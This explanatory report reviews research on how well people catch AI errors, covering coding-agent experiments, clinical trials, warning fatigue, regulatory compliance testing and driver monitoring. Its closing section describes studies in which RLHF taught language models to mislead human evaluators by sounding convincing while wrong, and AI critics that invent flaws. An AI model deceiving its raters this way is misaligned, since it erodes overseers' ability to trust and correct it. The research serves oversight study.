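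Nearly everyone did some checking of their own. The table follows the 71 tasks through the main route to a fix.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop-off came early, with people doing only generic checks in 23 tasks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code. A design that only prompted people to check would have helped little here, since they already did so in 65 of 71 tasks. A design that pointed out which requirements the tests had not covered might help more, though Dissanayake's team did not test this. In five tasks, people had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not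 recognise it.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of that difference must be time spent repairing the code, so it doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped them catch the defects they missed. People who caught defects also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure, which suggests that detecting inattentive reviewers with sensors would be difficult.

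Because participants had to repair the fault, they couldn't succeed just by distrusting everything. But the paper gives no false alarm rate for the correct code, so it is unclear how often their checking led them to break working code.

### What 36 people can show

The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 27.8% in the first three tasks to 51.4% in the last three. Between the two rounds, the researchers showed all participants how their first three solutions had done. This feedback may have helped, but no group went without it, so practice could explain some or all of the gain. The feedback also revealed what the study was testing. One participant concluded that there "might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Someone who checks more because they suspect a trap may check less in a job where they have no reason to expect one.

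Average confidence on the silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. People's checks became better targeted, but their confidence was still a poor guide to whether they had found the defect.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues propose that a visible failure briefly makes people check more carefully and that a single success may be enough to end this, though they call the evidence suggestive.

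This evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. The 11 tasks came from only six people. Even if each task counted as an independent observation, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 71% in the first group and from 0.2% to 41% in the second. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.046). The paper's overall figures also imply 14 fixes after a visible failure, but these two groups contain 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, making it two of 11, a standard exact test on the tasks gives a p-value of about 0.14.

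Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the failure had boosted their attention only temporarily, the rate should have returned to about that level afterward, but it fell to 9%. Chance probably played a part, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. The result is a good reason to run a larger trial, but a company shouldn't plan its reminders around it.

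The sample better supports the simpler conclusion that people who are actively checking can miss many defects while feeling sure of their work. It can't provide a general catch rate because there were only six silent defects, and the share of participants who fixed each one ranged from 8% to 75%. A different six could have produced a very different average.

### How developers oversee agents at work

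Professional developers describe some of the same habits. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews rely on developers' own accounts, so they can't measure how many errors anyone caught.

Much of the oversight took place before the agent wrote any code. Developers listed actions it must never take, drafted plans with it, and split large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. Few watched it work. They talked most about reviewing the finished code, where Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts:

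- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did
- treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct
- skimming code and summaries for anything odd
- trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects

Anyone who relies on the second shortcut will miss a silent defect. The fourth means that people check least in the areas they know least about. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said they had reviewed every line of the code and that the lines "looked legit".

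Developers took these shortcuts partly because code they had not written was slow to read, and because each time the agent fixed something they had to review everything again in case it had changed other parts. Some adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read every line of code destined for a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Since these developers mostly delegated small tasks, the interviews provide little evidence about how people would oversee an agent that works for hours on its own.

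Time pressure probably makes the shortcuts more tempting. In the experiment by Padmakumar's team, freelance programmers given one hour reused AI output directly about twice as often as those given four. This measures reliance in general, and it does not show whether a warning or prompt that helps an unhurried person would still help someone with a deadline.

### Do experts resist wrong advice?

Experts do better than novices, but wrong advice still misleads them. Among Dissanayake's participants, beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch's team, wrong suggestions also misled the most experienced radiologists least, but even they correctly rated fewer than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion.

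*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

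Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. That difference is an average over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

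Twenty hours of training did not make the physicians in this trial immune to flawed AI advice, which matters for laws that rely on training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians given flawed advice did better or worse than they would have alone.

Dermatologists were more discerning in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

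Participants switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right, but they also abandoned their own answer 35.4% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong. The gap was much wider than in the hotel review experiment, where the two rates were almost equal, but it depended heavily on the sources.

| Physician's view of the AI's sources | Adopted right advice | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong |
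|---|---|---|
| At least one supported its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Looking for support in the sources was a sensible strategy. The AI's answer was right 92.9% of the time when most raters agreed that at least one source supported it, and 65.8% of the time when they found no support. But when a source seemed to support the answer, physicians followed wrong advice nearly as often as right advice. So a source can mislead even an expert who has opened it and thought about it, whereas the problem in earlier experiments was unopened links.

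The numbers in the right-hand column are small. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign supportive sources at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been the most plausible ones. Physicians had to answer first and rate every source, which probably made them more careful than they would be in a busy clinic.

### When do users verify an answer?

Customers and patients usually have even less reason to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, the review that found general warnings weak, covers assistants that answer on an organisation's behalf, such as an airline's chatbot or an employer's help tool. Their users want to change a booking or understand a benefit, and assessing the system isn't part of that task.

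Blanchard and colleagues distinguish whether a user suspects that such an adviser's wrong answer needs checking, whether they check it successfully, and whether they act on it. For example, a traveller could doubt what a chatbot says about refunds, look at the wrong page of the airline's website, and come away reassured.

Nearly all the studies in the review measure the last of these, but 10 of the 18 examine neither suspicion nor checking. If a warning fails in one of those 10, the researchers can't tell whether users ignored it or took it seriously but checked badly. The first problem calls for a more noticeable warning and the second for better sources. Dissanayake's tasks help separate the two, since they showed that most people tried to check but many checked the wrong thing.

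Blanchard's team cite research in which people seldom questioned the truth of what they were told in cooperative conversation unless something prompted them to. Visible contradictions can prompt them, and sources make checking easier. None of the reviewed studies varied the subject to test whether people check medical or financial answers more carefully than trivial ones. An organisation may also undermine its own small-print warnings to check the assistant's answers by marketing the assistant as reliable.

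### Warnings and prompts that people stop noticing

Disclaimers and friction may become less effective through habituation, as users respond less to things that keep recurring. A single short session is badly suited to detecting this. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users whose agents repeatedly ask permission to continue stop paying close attention to what they are approving. It is a position paper with no new data, so it doesn't establish how quickly this happens or how much harm it does.

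A prompt's value depends heavily on how quickly its benefit fades. Suppose a prompt helps people catch an extra 15 errors in every 100 during the first week, and the benefit halves each week. Over ten weeks, the average gain would be three errors in every 100, but a company that tested the prompt for an hour would report 15. If the benefit instead settled at ten after the first week, the prompt would be worth keeping for high-stakes answers.

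Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers place friction at strategic points and that employers rotate reviewers and teach them to recognise fatigue. Fewer interruptions should slow habituation, but this is a reasonable guess, not a measured result. Placing friction well also depends on the system identifying which moments need an interruption.

### Losing the skill needed to check

People may also become worse at catching errors because they get less practice at the work. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people and analysed data from 1,058 of them. Some participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more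 questions.

| Experiment | Solved: after using AI | Solved: no AI before | Skipped: after using AI | Skipped: no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers, so that group kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, everyone took a short pretest without AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

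How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems on their own, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. But people chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

"Loss of skill" may overstate these results. The comparison group had just practised on its own, so part of the gap is practice that the AI group missed. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, and they could skip questions without penalty. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so the effect could have vanished by the next day or grown with months of use. The tests also measured how well people solve problems, not how well they spot an AI's mistakes. The two skills are probably related, because someone who can't calculate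 a notice period will struggle to tell when an assistant has calculated it wrongly.

Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study of longer use, in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. They don't specify whether the drop is relative or in percentage points. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the decline. If the effect is real, a hospital's doctors could catch fewer of the AI's mistakes each year, even if the software and its safeguards stayed the same.

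Regular work without AI might preserve the skill, but it gives up some of the AI's benefit. Bengio and colleagues also mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff rely too much on a system. Drills would at least reveal a decline in time to respond.

### Evidence from products in use

One randomised trial in real clinics gives some grounds for optimism. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether doctors who received a chatbot's assessments copied them. A classifier could barely distinguish these doctors' consultation notes from those of doctors without the chatbot. The two groups also showed no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

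That is fairly good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't rule out overreliance. If the chatbot was wrong about one patient in 50 and the doctor accepted the error each time, the notes as a whole would look much the same. To detect overreliance, the researchers would have needed to identify the chatbot's wrong assessments and see what happened to those patients. The trial also didn't test a design meant to reduce overreliance, because it compared having the chatbot with not having it.

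The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of field trials of such designs. Blanchard and colleagues say that field studies of how people respond to errors by organisation-backed advisers are rare, and they label only one of the 18 studies in their table a field experiment. That experiment gave management consultants tasks that AI was good or bad at, and it tested training in how to write prompts, not a change to a product that customers were using.

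Such trials are hard to run partly because they need to be large. Suppose a redesign cuts the share of wrong answers that people accept from 40% to 30% in the first week, and a company wants to know whether half of that gain has disappeared after six months. Detecting the original gain required 353 error trials per group. By the same calculation, detecting the loss would require about 2,900 per group at each of the two times. Testing the same people twice would reduce that number somewhat, but some people would drop out over the six months, and those who found the redesign annoying would probably drop out first.

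## How could a regulator test whether the duty has been met?

A regulator could give a system's intended users a set of outputs with known errors and measure how many they catch. The EU AI Act doesn't prescribe such a test, and its technical standard on human oversight is still a draft. Inspecting documents would be cheaper, but a provider can have excellent documents even if its users miss most of the system's mistakes.

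### Checklists and experiments

In their position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments. Their sample checklist items come almost directly from Article 14. An auditor would confirm that overseers know they may trust AI outputs too much, that they have had adequate training on the system's capacities and limitations, and that the system has a stop button.

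Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads job applications and tells recruiters which applicants lack a required qualification. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so Article 14 applies. Recruiters see a notice about automation bias when they first log in, take a one-hour online course, and have a red button that halts the system. The assistant passes all three items even if recruiters miss most of its mistakes, because no item measures how many they catch.

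Adding items to the list wouldn't necessarily help. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that it could grow without end, to cover things such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. Each new item would be another condition that might help people catch errors. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training and would have passed a demanding item on it, but flawed advice still lowered their scores.

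In an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they detected wrong outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the system correctly. This is expensive and requires people trained in psychology or a related field. A result from one workplace may not hold in another, and it is unclear how often to repeat the experiment as models and staff change.

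Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment only if the checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. But the recruitment assistant's checklist result is clear, so a regulator following this rule would never test it. A better trigger for an experiment would be how much harm an uncaught error can do.

The guidance now available to companies mostly produces evidence of a careful process. AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, comes closest to a real test. It recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately gives some wrong outputs to see whether its future users notice. In one example, insulin pump software proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to spot it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. AESIA expects the deployer to run these exercises before release and during training, and to analyse the responses. But it doesn't specify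 how many errors to plant or how many of them users must catch. The only document it lists under this heading is a set of manuals describing the forced-error function, which a provider could write without anyone having used the function.

Under Microsoft's framework, product teams judge how much damage the AI's mistakes could do, partly by imagining the news headline if users accepted them. They then check the design through expert reviews and usability tests. Accuracy on a task is one suggested measure and is close to what a regulator needs, but the framework has no pass mark either.

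### How other fields test people who supervise machines

Road vehicles offer the nearest legal parallel. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer a car and control its speed while the driver remains responsible. It names overreliance as a safety risk and notes that drivers are likely to supervise less as a system gets better. Manufacturers must "avoid driver overreliance", a duty that sounds as hard to test as anything in Article 14. The regulation makes it testable by counting it as met when the car follows detailed rules on informing, monitoring and warning the driver.

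In the original 2024 version, these are the latest permitted responses when a driver keeps looking away from the road at more than 10 km/h:

| Time looking away | Response |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | A warning to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | A stronger warning with sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | An instruction to take control at once |
| 18 seconds | The car begins bringing itself to a safe stop |

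The system must warn drivers within five seconds of their taking their hands off the wheel, or within ten if it can confirm that they are still looking where they should. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 139 metres in five seconds, and 500 metres before the system must begin to stop it. If a driver's inattention triggers more than one such stop, the system must become unavailable for the rest of the trip.

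Authorities assess the manufacturer's documents, test the car on a track and on public roads, and receive a report from the manufacturer at least once a year. The car must pass each basic track test twice, and it gets a third run if it fails one of the first two. Two inspectors with stopwatches would agree on whether a warning came within five seconds, but they could not test a duty to keep people "aware" in this way.

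However, the inspector learns only how the car behaves. Even if every warning arrived on time, drivers could still fail to notice that the car had misread a junction. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), argues that looking towards the road doesn't guarantee that a driver is mentally ready to act, because eye-tracking can't detect a wandering mind. UNECE concedes this in the regulation's introduction. The rule still has value, since it should catch a driver who is reading a phone, but looking at the road is only a precondition for catching the car's errors.

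A rule for AI assistants could easily make the same substitution. It might require recruiters to keep each application open for 20 seconds before confirming a rejection. This would stop a recruiter from approving 200 files at four seconds each, but it wouldn't make them find the missing certificate. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake's team, nearly everyone made extra checks, but most of the hidden defects still got through.

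Companies also have reason to bargain over precise thresholds. Tesla's *Article 39* page lists exemptions the company has requested from the regulation, including permission to withhold hands-on warnings on highways as long as a camera can monitor the driver. Tesla argues that some of the rules make its system so much less usable and comfortable that people won't adopt it, which will make roads less safe. Providers of AI assistants could make the same argument about friction, and they would sometimes be right. EU countries may vote on Tesla's system on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

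The general rules are loosening too. The new version lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways and lets the car overtake without their prior approval. When countries discussed the draft, UNECE recorded a reservation from Norway, whose representative welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but thought the extensions might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. A UN committee adopted the amendments in June 2026, according to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*.

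Approval tests also can't show how people will behave after months of use. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman asked the federal road-safety agency in September 2026 whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The 43 sleeping drivers are a good reason to collect data after approval, but they don't establish a failure rate, because nobody knows how many drivers the cameras kept awake. ETSC complains that the EU has no central body to monitor crashes involving assisted driving, whereas manufacturers in the United States must report them to a national agency.

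Airports test baggage screeners directly, using a method called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that the threat was fictional. EU aviation-security rules include requirements for this method. It measures screeners' detection rate during ordinary shifts, and it is safe because the screener learns the truth before the bag moves on.

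The detection rate may overstate how well screeners detect real threats. Screeners may come to recognise the pictures, and adding fictional threats means they see threats more often than they otherwise would, which tends to make people better at reporting them. An airport also has to check false alarms.

Medical-device regulators use a smaller test that focuses more on why users make mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends that representative users try the final design in realistic conditions and perform every task in which a mistake could cause serious harm. It suggests at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients. Researchers observe the mistakes and ask why they happened, and the manufacturer has to address the causes or justify the remaining risk.

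A test with 15 people is large enough to find many design faults but too small to certify the rate at which users detect errors. A fault that affects 10% of users has a 79% chance of affecting at least one of the 15. But if six of the 15 missed a planted error, the true share of users who would miss it could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 68%.

### A test for an AI assistant

A test of the recruitment assistant could use defined user groups, as medical device tests do, and planted errors, as airports do. The table sets out one possible version, though the AI Act doesn't require this particular form.

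| Step | Who does it | Who pays | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the use and the users | Provider | Provider | Describe users as more expert than they are |
| Choose the seeded errors | Independent laboratory | Provider, through a fee | Build an interface that flags only the known test errors |
| Compare the design with a plain one | Laboratory chosen by the regulator | Provider, through a fee | Pick a terrible design for comparison, or run many trials and report the best |
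| Apply the pass mark | Regulator | Regulator | Make users suspicious of everything |
| Retest after updates | Provider for minor changes, laboratory for major ones | Provider | Call a new model a minor update |
| Monitor errors in use | Deployer, with spot checks by the regulator | Deployer | Warn staff about the test, or plant easy errors |

The statement of use determines who takes part in the test and how fast they work. The provider might specify experienced recruiters who review 40 applications an hour. If an employer later makes its recruiters review 120 an hour, the test result no longer covers that workplace, and the employer can't use it as a defence. This would help divide responsibility between the provider, who controls the interface, and the deployer, who controls the workload.

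The laboratory needs the provider's error records so that it can match the seeded errors to the assistant's real ones. The assistant may, for example, overlook certificates on the second page of a scan, or foreign qualifications with unfamiliar names. The regulator can keep a large pool of such cases secret and replace some after every test. The regulator should also choose the laboratory, because providers pay for the tests and will otherwise favour laboratories that rarely fail anyone.

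For the comparison, the regulator would publish a reference design for each type of assistant. Here, this could be the assistant's answer in plain text, with the application one click away. Every provider would then have to beat the same design, so none could choose an especially bad one for comparison.

Providers would also have to register every trial before it began. A redesign with no effect has about a 2.5% chance of producing a statistically significant improvement in a single trial. If the provider quietly runs ten trials, the chance of at least one such result is about 22%.

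Updates are harder to test because an assistant may get a new model every few months, and a human trial each time would be too slow. Under UNECE's driving rules, the manufacturer reports a change and the authority decides whether to extend the approval, ask for more tests or require a new approval. A software identifier ties the approval to particular versions. For the recruitment assistant, a laboratory could first run the new model on the stored applications without recruiters. If it made the same kinds of errors at similar rates, the approval could continue. If it made a new kind of error, such as misreading dates, the laboratory would have to test whether recruiters notice.

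Airports test screeners during live work, whereas AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because a planted mistake in live work could cause a real one. That restriction is sensible for insulin, where a patient might act on a dose at once. Recruitment is slower, so the assistant could hold every rejection for a day and withdraw the planted errors before any letters went out, much as the airport software reveals that its gun is fictional. Recruiters wouldn't know which cases were tests, so the result would be closer to their ordinary performance than one from a training exercise.

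The regulator should publish the results, including how often users caught each kind of error. Popa reports that Tesla asked to keep the safety file behind its European approval confidential. A provider may have good reasons to protect its source code, but an employer choosing between two recruitment assistants needs to know how many mistakes people catch with each.

### What should count as a pass?

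The regulator could require that users catch a fixed share of errors, that they catch more than they would with the reference design, or only that the provider follow a sound process.

Requiring users to catch a fixed share of errors, such as half, is the easiest standard to explain and the closest to what an applicant cares about. But the share they catch depends on how hard the errors are to spot. When a new model makes fewer but subtler mistakes, users may catch a smaller share of them and still accept fewer wrong outputs. The standard could therefore approve the old model and reject the safer new one.

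Measuring improvement over the reference design avoids much of this problem, since people face the same errors with both designs. But people can do better than they did with the reference design and still miss most of the errors.

The regulator also needs to choose the permitted rise in false alarms carefully. A design that only makes people more suspicious can pass even a test that requires detection to rise by at least ten percentage points and lets the false alarm rate rise by no more than five.

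| Design | Errors caught | Right outputs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 10% | 1.03 |
| Redesign that adds suspicion | 50% | 15% | 1.04 |
| Redesign that adds discernment | 50% | 10% | 1.28 |

Both redesigns meet the rule, but only the second makes people noticeably better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The regulator could reduce the permitted rise to two points. Suspicion alone would then add only about four points to the detection rate, well short of the required ten. However, under the assumptions used earlier for planning a trial, ruling out so small a rise would take nearly 900 people per group. Keeping the five-point ceiling and also requiring a statistically significant rise in d′ would take fewer people, roughly 320 per group if the redesign were as good as the one in the last row.

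A regulator should also compare people using the assistant with people working alone, across all their decisions. A rule based only on cases where the AI was wrong would have banned the friction designs in the meal experiment by Buçinca's team, although people did better overall with those designs than alone.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. It describes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: people take over when the system fails, they catch its errors, or they and the system together do better than either would alone. The proposed pass mark requires the second. Requiring the third would be too strict for now, because even carefully designed explanations often fail to achieve it.

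A sound process is the weakest evidence that people catch errors, but reviewing the process can reveal problems that an experiment would miss. Gaube and colleagues offer auditors and regulators a template for recording who monitors a system, what information they get and when they can intervene. When they applied it to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk of diffuse responsibility, which could arise if each overseer left the checking to the other. A trial that tested recruiters one at a time would not have revealed this risk.

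The best rule for a high-risk assistant would therefore require an improvement over the reference design, including a rise in d′, and process records to cover what the trial can't. Adding a fixed minimum makes sense where a single missed error could kill someone, provided the regulator sets it separately for each kind of error.

### Why override rates prove little

Companies may prefer to report how often their staff override the AI. This figure is easy to produce because the system can log both what it proposed and what the person finally did, as AESIA recommends. But it doesn't show whether the overrides were right.

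Suppose the assistant assesses 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. One recruiter overrides it 50 times and catches all 50 mistakes. Another also overrides it 50 times, but catches five mistakes and rejects 45 correct outputs. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the second did little better than someone overriding at random, who would catch two or three mistakes.

Changes over time are just as ambiguous. If the override rate falls from 5% to 2%, the model may have improved or the recruiters may have stopped checking its output. The yearly reports on assisted driving have a similar weakness. Manufacturers must state how often a car stopped itself because the driver was unresponsive, but a fall in that number could mean drivers are paying more attention or have learned to pass the camera's checks without doing so.

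A target override rate would make matters worse, because recruiters who had to override 5% of outputs could meet it by overturning a few at random. The logs become useful if experts check a random sample of both overridden and accepted outputs. Most of the undetected errors will be among the accepted outputs, and a company that studies only overrides will never examine those.

### Small firms and missing answers

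Such a test may cost too much for a small company. Langer, Lazar and Baum worry that businesses that can't afford a compliance department might avoid AI because they can't tell what the law requires. Suppose 640 recruiters are each paid €40 for an hour in the trial, and preparing the cases and analysing the results costs another €30,000. The total is €55,600, which could be a serious expense for a start-up.

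Whether that is too much depends on how many people the system affects. If the assistant handles 100,000 applications a year and gets 2% wrong, a gain of ten percentage points in detection would catch 200 more mistakes a year. If the provider adopted the better design because of the test, the test would have cost €278 per extra mistake caught in the first year. For an assistant that handles 1,000 applications a year, the figure would be €27,800. An exemption should therefore depend on the number and seriousness of the decisions rather than the size of the provider, because a company with five employees can sell software that screens a million people.

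Small providers could also split the cost of a trial, which would come to about €5,560 each if ten of them used the same review screen. A regulator could organise the joint trial through a sandbox, a supervised testing programme like the Spanish pilot that produced AESIA's guideline. The result would hold only for assistants that make similar errors for similar users, so each company would still have to check its own error records. For systems whose mistakes do less harm, a study of 15 users would at least find the worst faults.

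Vague rules are costly for small firms too. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that without concrete standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best possible. A large company can pay lawyers to make that argument, but a small one would probably be better off with a published test it can budget for.

A more serious difficulty is the lack of agreed right answers, which also makes automation bias hard to prove in court. An experimenter can't plant an unfair shortlist without a standard of fairness, and some definitions of fairness are incompatible.

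The laboratory could avoid part of the problem by testing with violations of a rule that everyone accepts. For example, it could put two applications with identical qualifications and experience but different names in the same batch, and have the assistant recommend only one. A careful recruiter should notice the inconsistency, whichever definition of fairness they prefer. For other judgements, experts could assess the cases independently, and the laboratory could use only the cases on which nearly all of them agreed.

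This leaves out the contested cases, which may be where people most need to resist the AI. Recruiters who catch 80% of missing certificates might catch very little discrimination, because a biased shortlist can look reasonable when each applicant is reviewed separately. The regulator should state which kinds of error the approval covers. It would have to rely on process records and statistics from many decisions, such as selection rates for different groups, to check for the other kinds.

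## What does this mean for supervising AI through human checkers?

Developers train many AI models on human ratings, so people's ability to catch errors shapes these models before anyone uses them. If raters approve convincing mistakes, training can make those mistakes more common. Developers have tried to prevent this by giving raters AI help, which can make raters more accurate overall. But in a large comparison from October 2026, people with AI help were much less likely to be right when the AI was wrong, which is when a human checker matters most.

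### How a missed error affects training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method of training on ratings. People rate a model's answers or choose the better of two. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings, and the developer then trains the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. No step compares an answer with the truth, so correctness raises an answer's score only when raters can recognize it.

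Random mistakes by raters do limited harm. If tired raters approve 20% of wrong contract deadlines, however the answer is worded, they still approve correct deadlines more often, and a reward model can learn the difference from enough ratings. Overreliance causes systematic mistakes. Suppose raters approve 65% of wrong deadlines that cite a clause and 40% of those that don't. An assistant trained on these ratings then scores better by citing a clause, even if the date is wrong, and it learns this more reliably with more ratings.

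Raters also approve accurate answers. If they approve 90% of correct deadlines, a model that can learn to read contracts gains more from getting dates right than from making wrong ones sound convincing. The danger is greatest on questions the model can't answer, because training can then improve only how convincing it sounds.

AI raters now do some of this work, but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that developers still train and test those raters on human judgements. Human mistakes can therefore still enter at that earlier stage. Mitchell and colleagues describe, but don't measure, the risk of a feedback loop in which using AI agents wears down people's oversight skills and their weaker oversight then affects the training of later agents.

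### Does training on ratings make errors harder to catch?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small, older models. One answered questions about long texts and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
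|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests, as a stand-in for human checks | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but evaluators approved their work more often. The evaluators spent at least as long on the later outputs, so reduced effort doesn't explain the increase. When the researchers rewarded a model for being correct, its wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

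*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* later cast doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut most of the texts short during training. In about 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining passage didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the text. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right.

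Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in the version trained on chatbot users' preferences. They also switched to a newer model and made smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. When they restored the faults but kept the newer model, it learned to do little better than guessing, so access to the full text seems to explain most of the gain.

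Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. The percentages in the table still measure what people approved, but they are a poor estimate of what a well-run training process would do. Chandna's team doesn't dispute the general risk, and says that training on user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products.

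### AI critics

Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check unaided, often by giving the checker AI help. One form of help is a critic, a model that lists possible faults in another model's work. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), an early example, reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques.

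Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic model to review ChatGPT's code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code so that the researchers would know what a reviewer should find. Other contractors, typically with five years of Python experience, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each piece. The critic caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

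The critic also reported more problems that were trivial or didn't exist. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer false problems than the critic alone. But their reviews were no more complete than the critic's. They mainly removed bad comments and seldom pointed out problems the critic had missed.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these reviews they lowered the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favors the critic because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Some of those reviewers may also have believed a false criticism.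 OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes label answers wrongly after seeing problems the critic has made up.

Critics helped least in another test, where people most needed help. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs solved a hard competition problem, and critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspect the cause was unequal computing effort, since the AI had needed many attempts to produce a working solution and the critic had only one attempt to find the bug.

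Catching more bugs should give developers better training data, but the experiment didn't test whether it leads to a better model. Testing this would require training one model with critic-assisted ratings and another without, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive. They warn that critics could introduce new, consistent biases while removing some human ones.

### Debate

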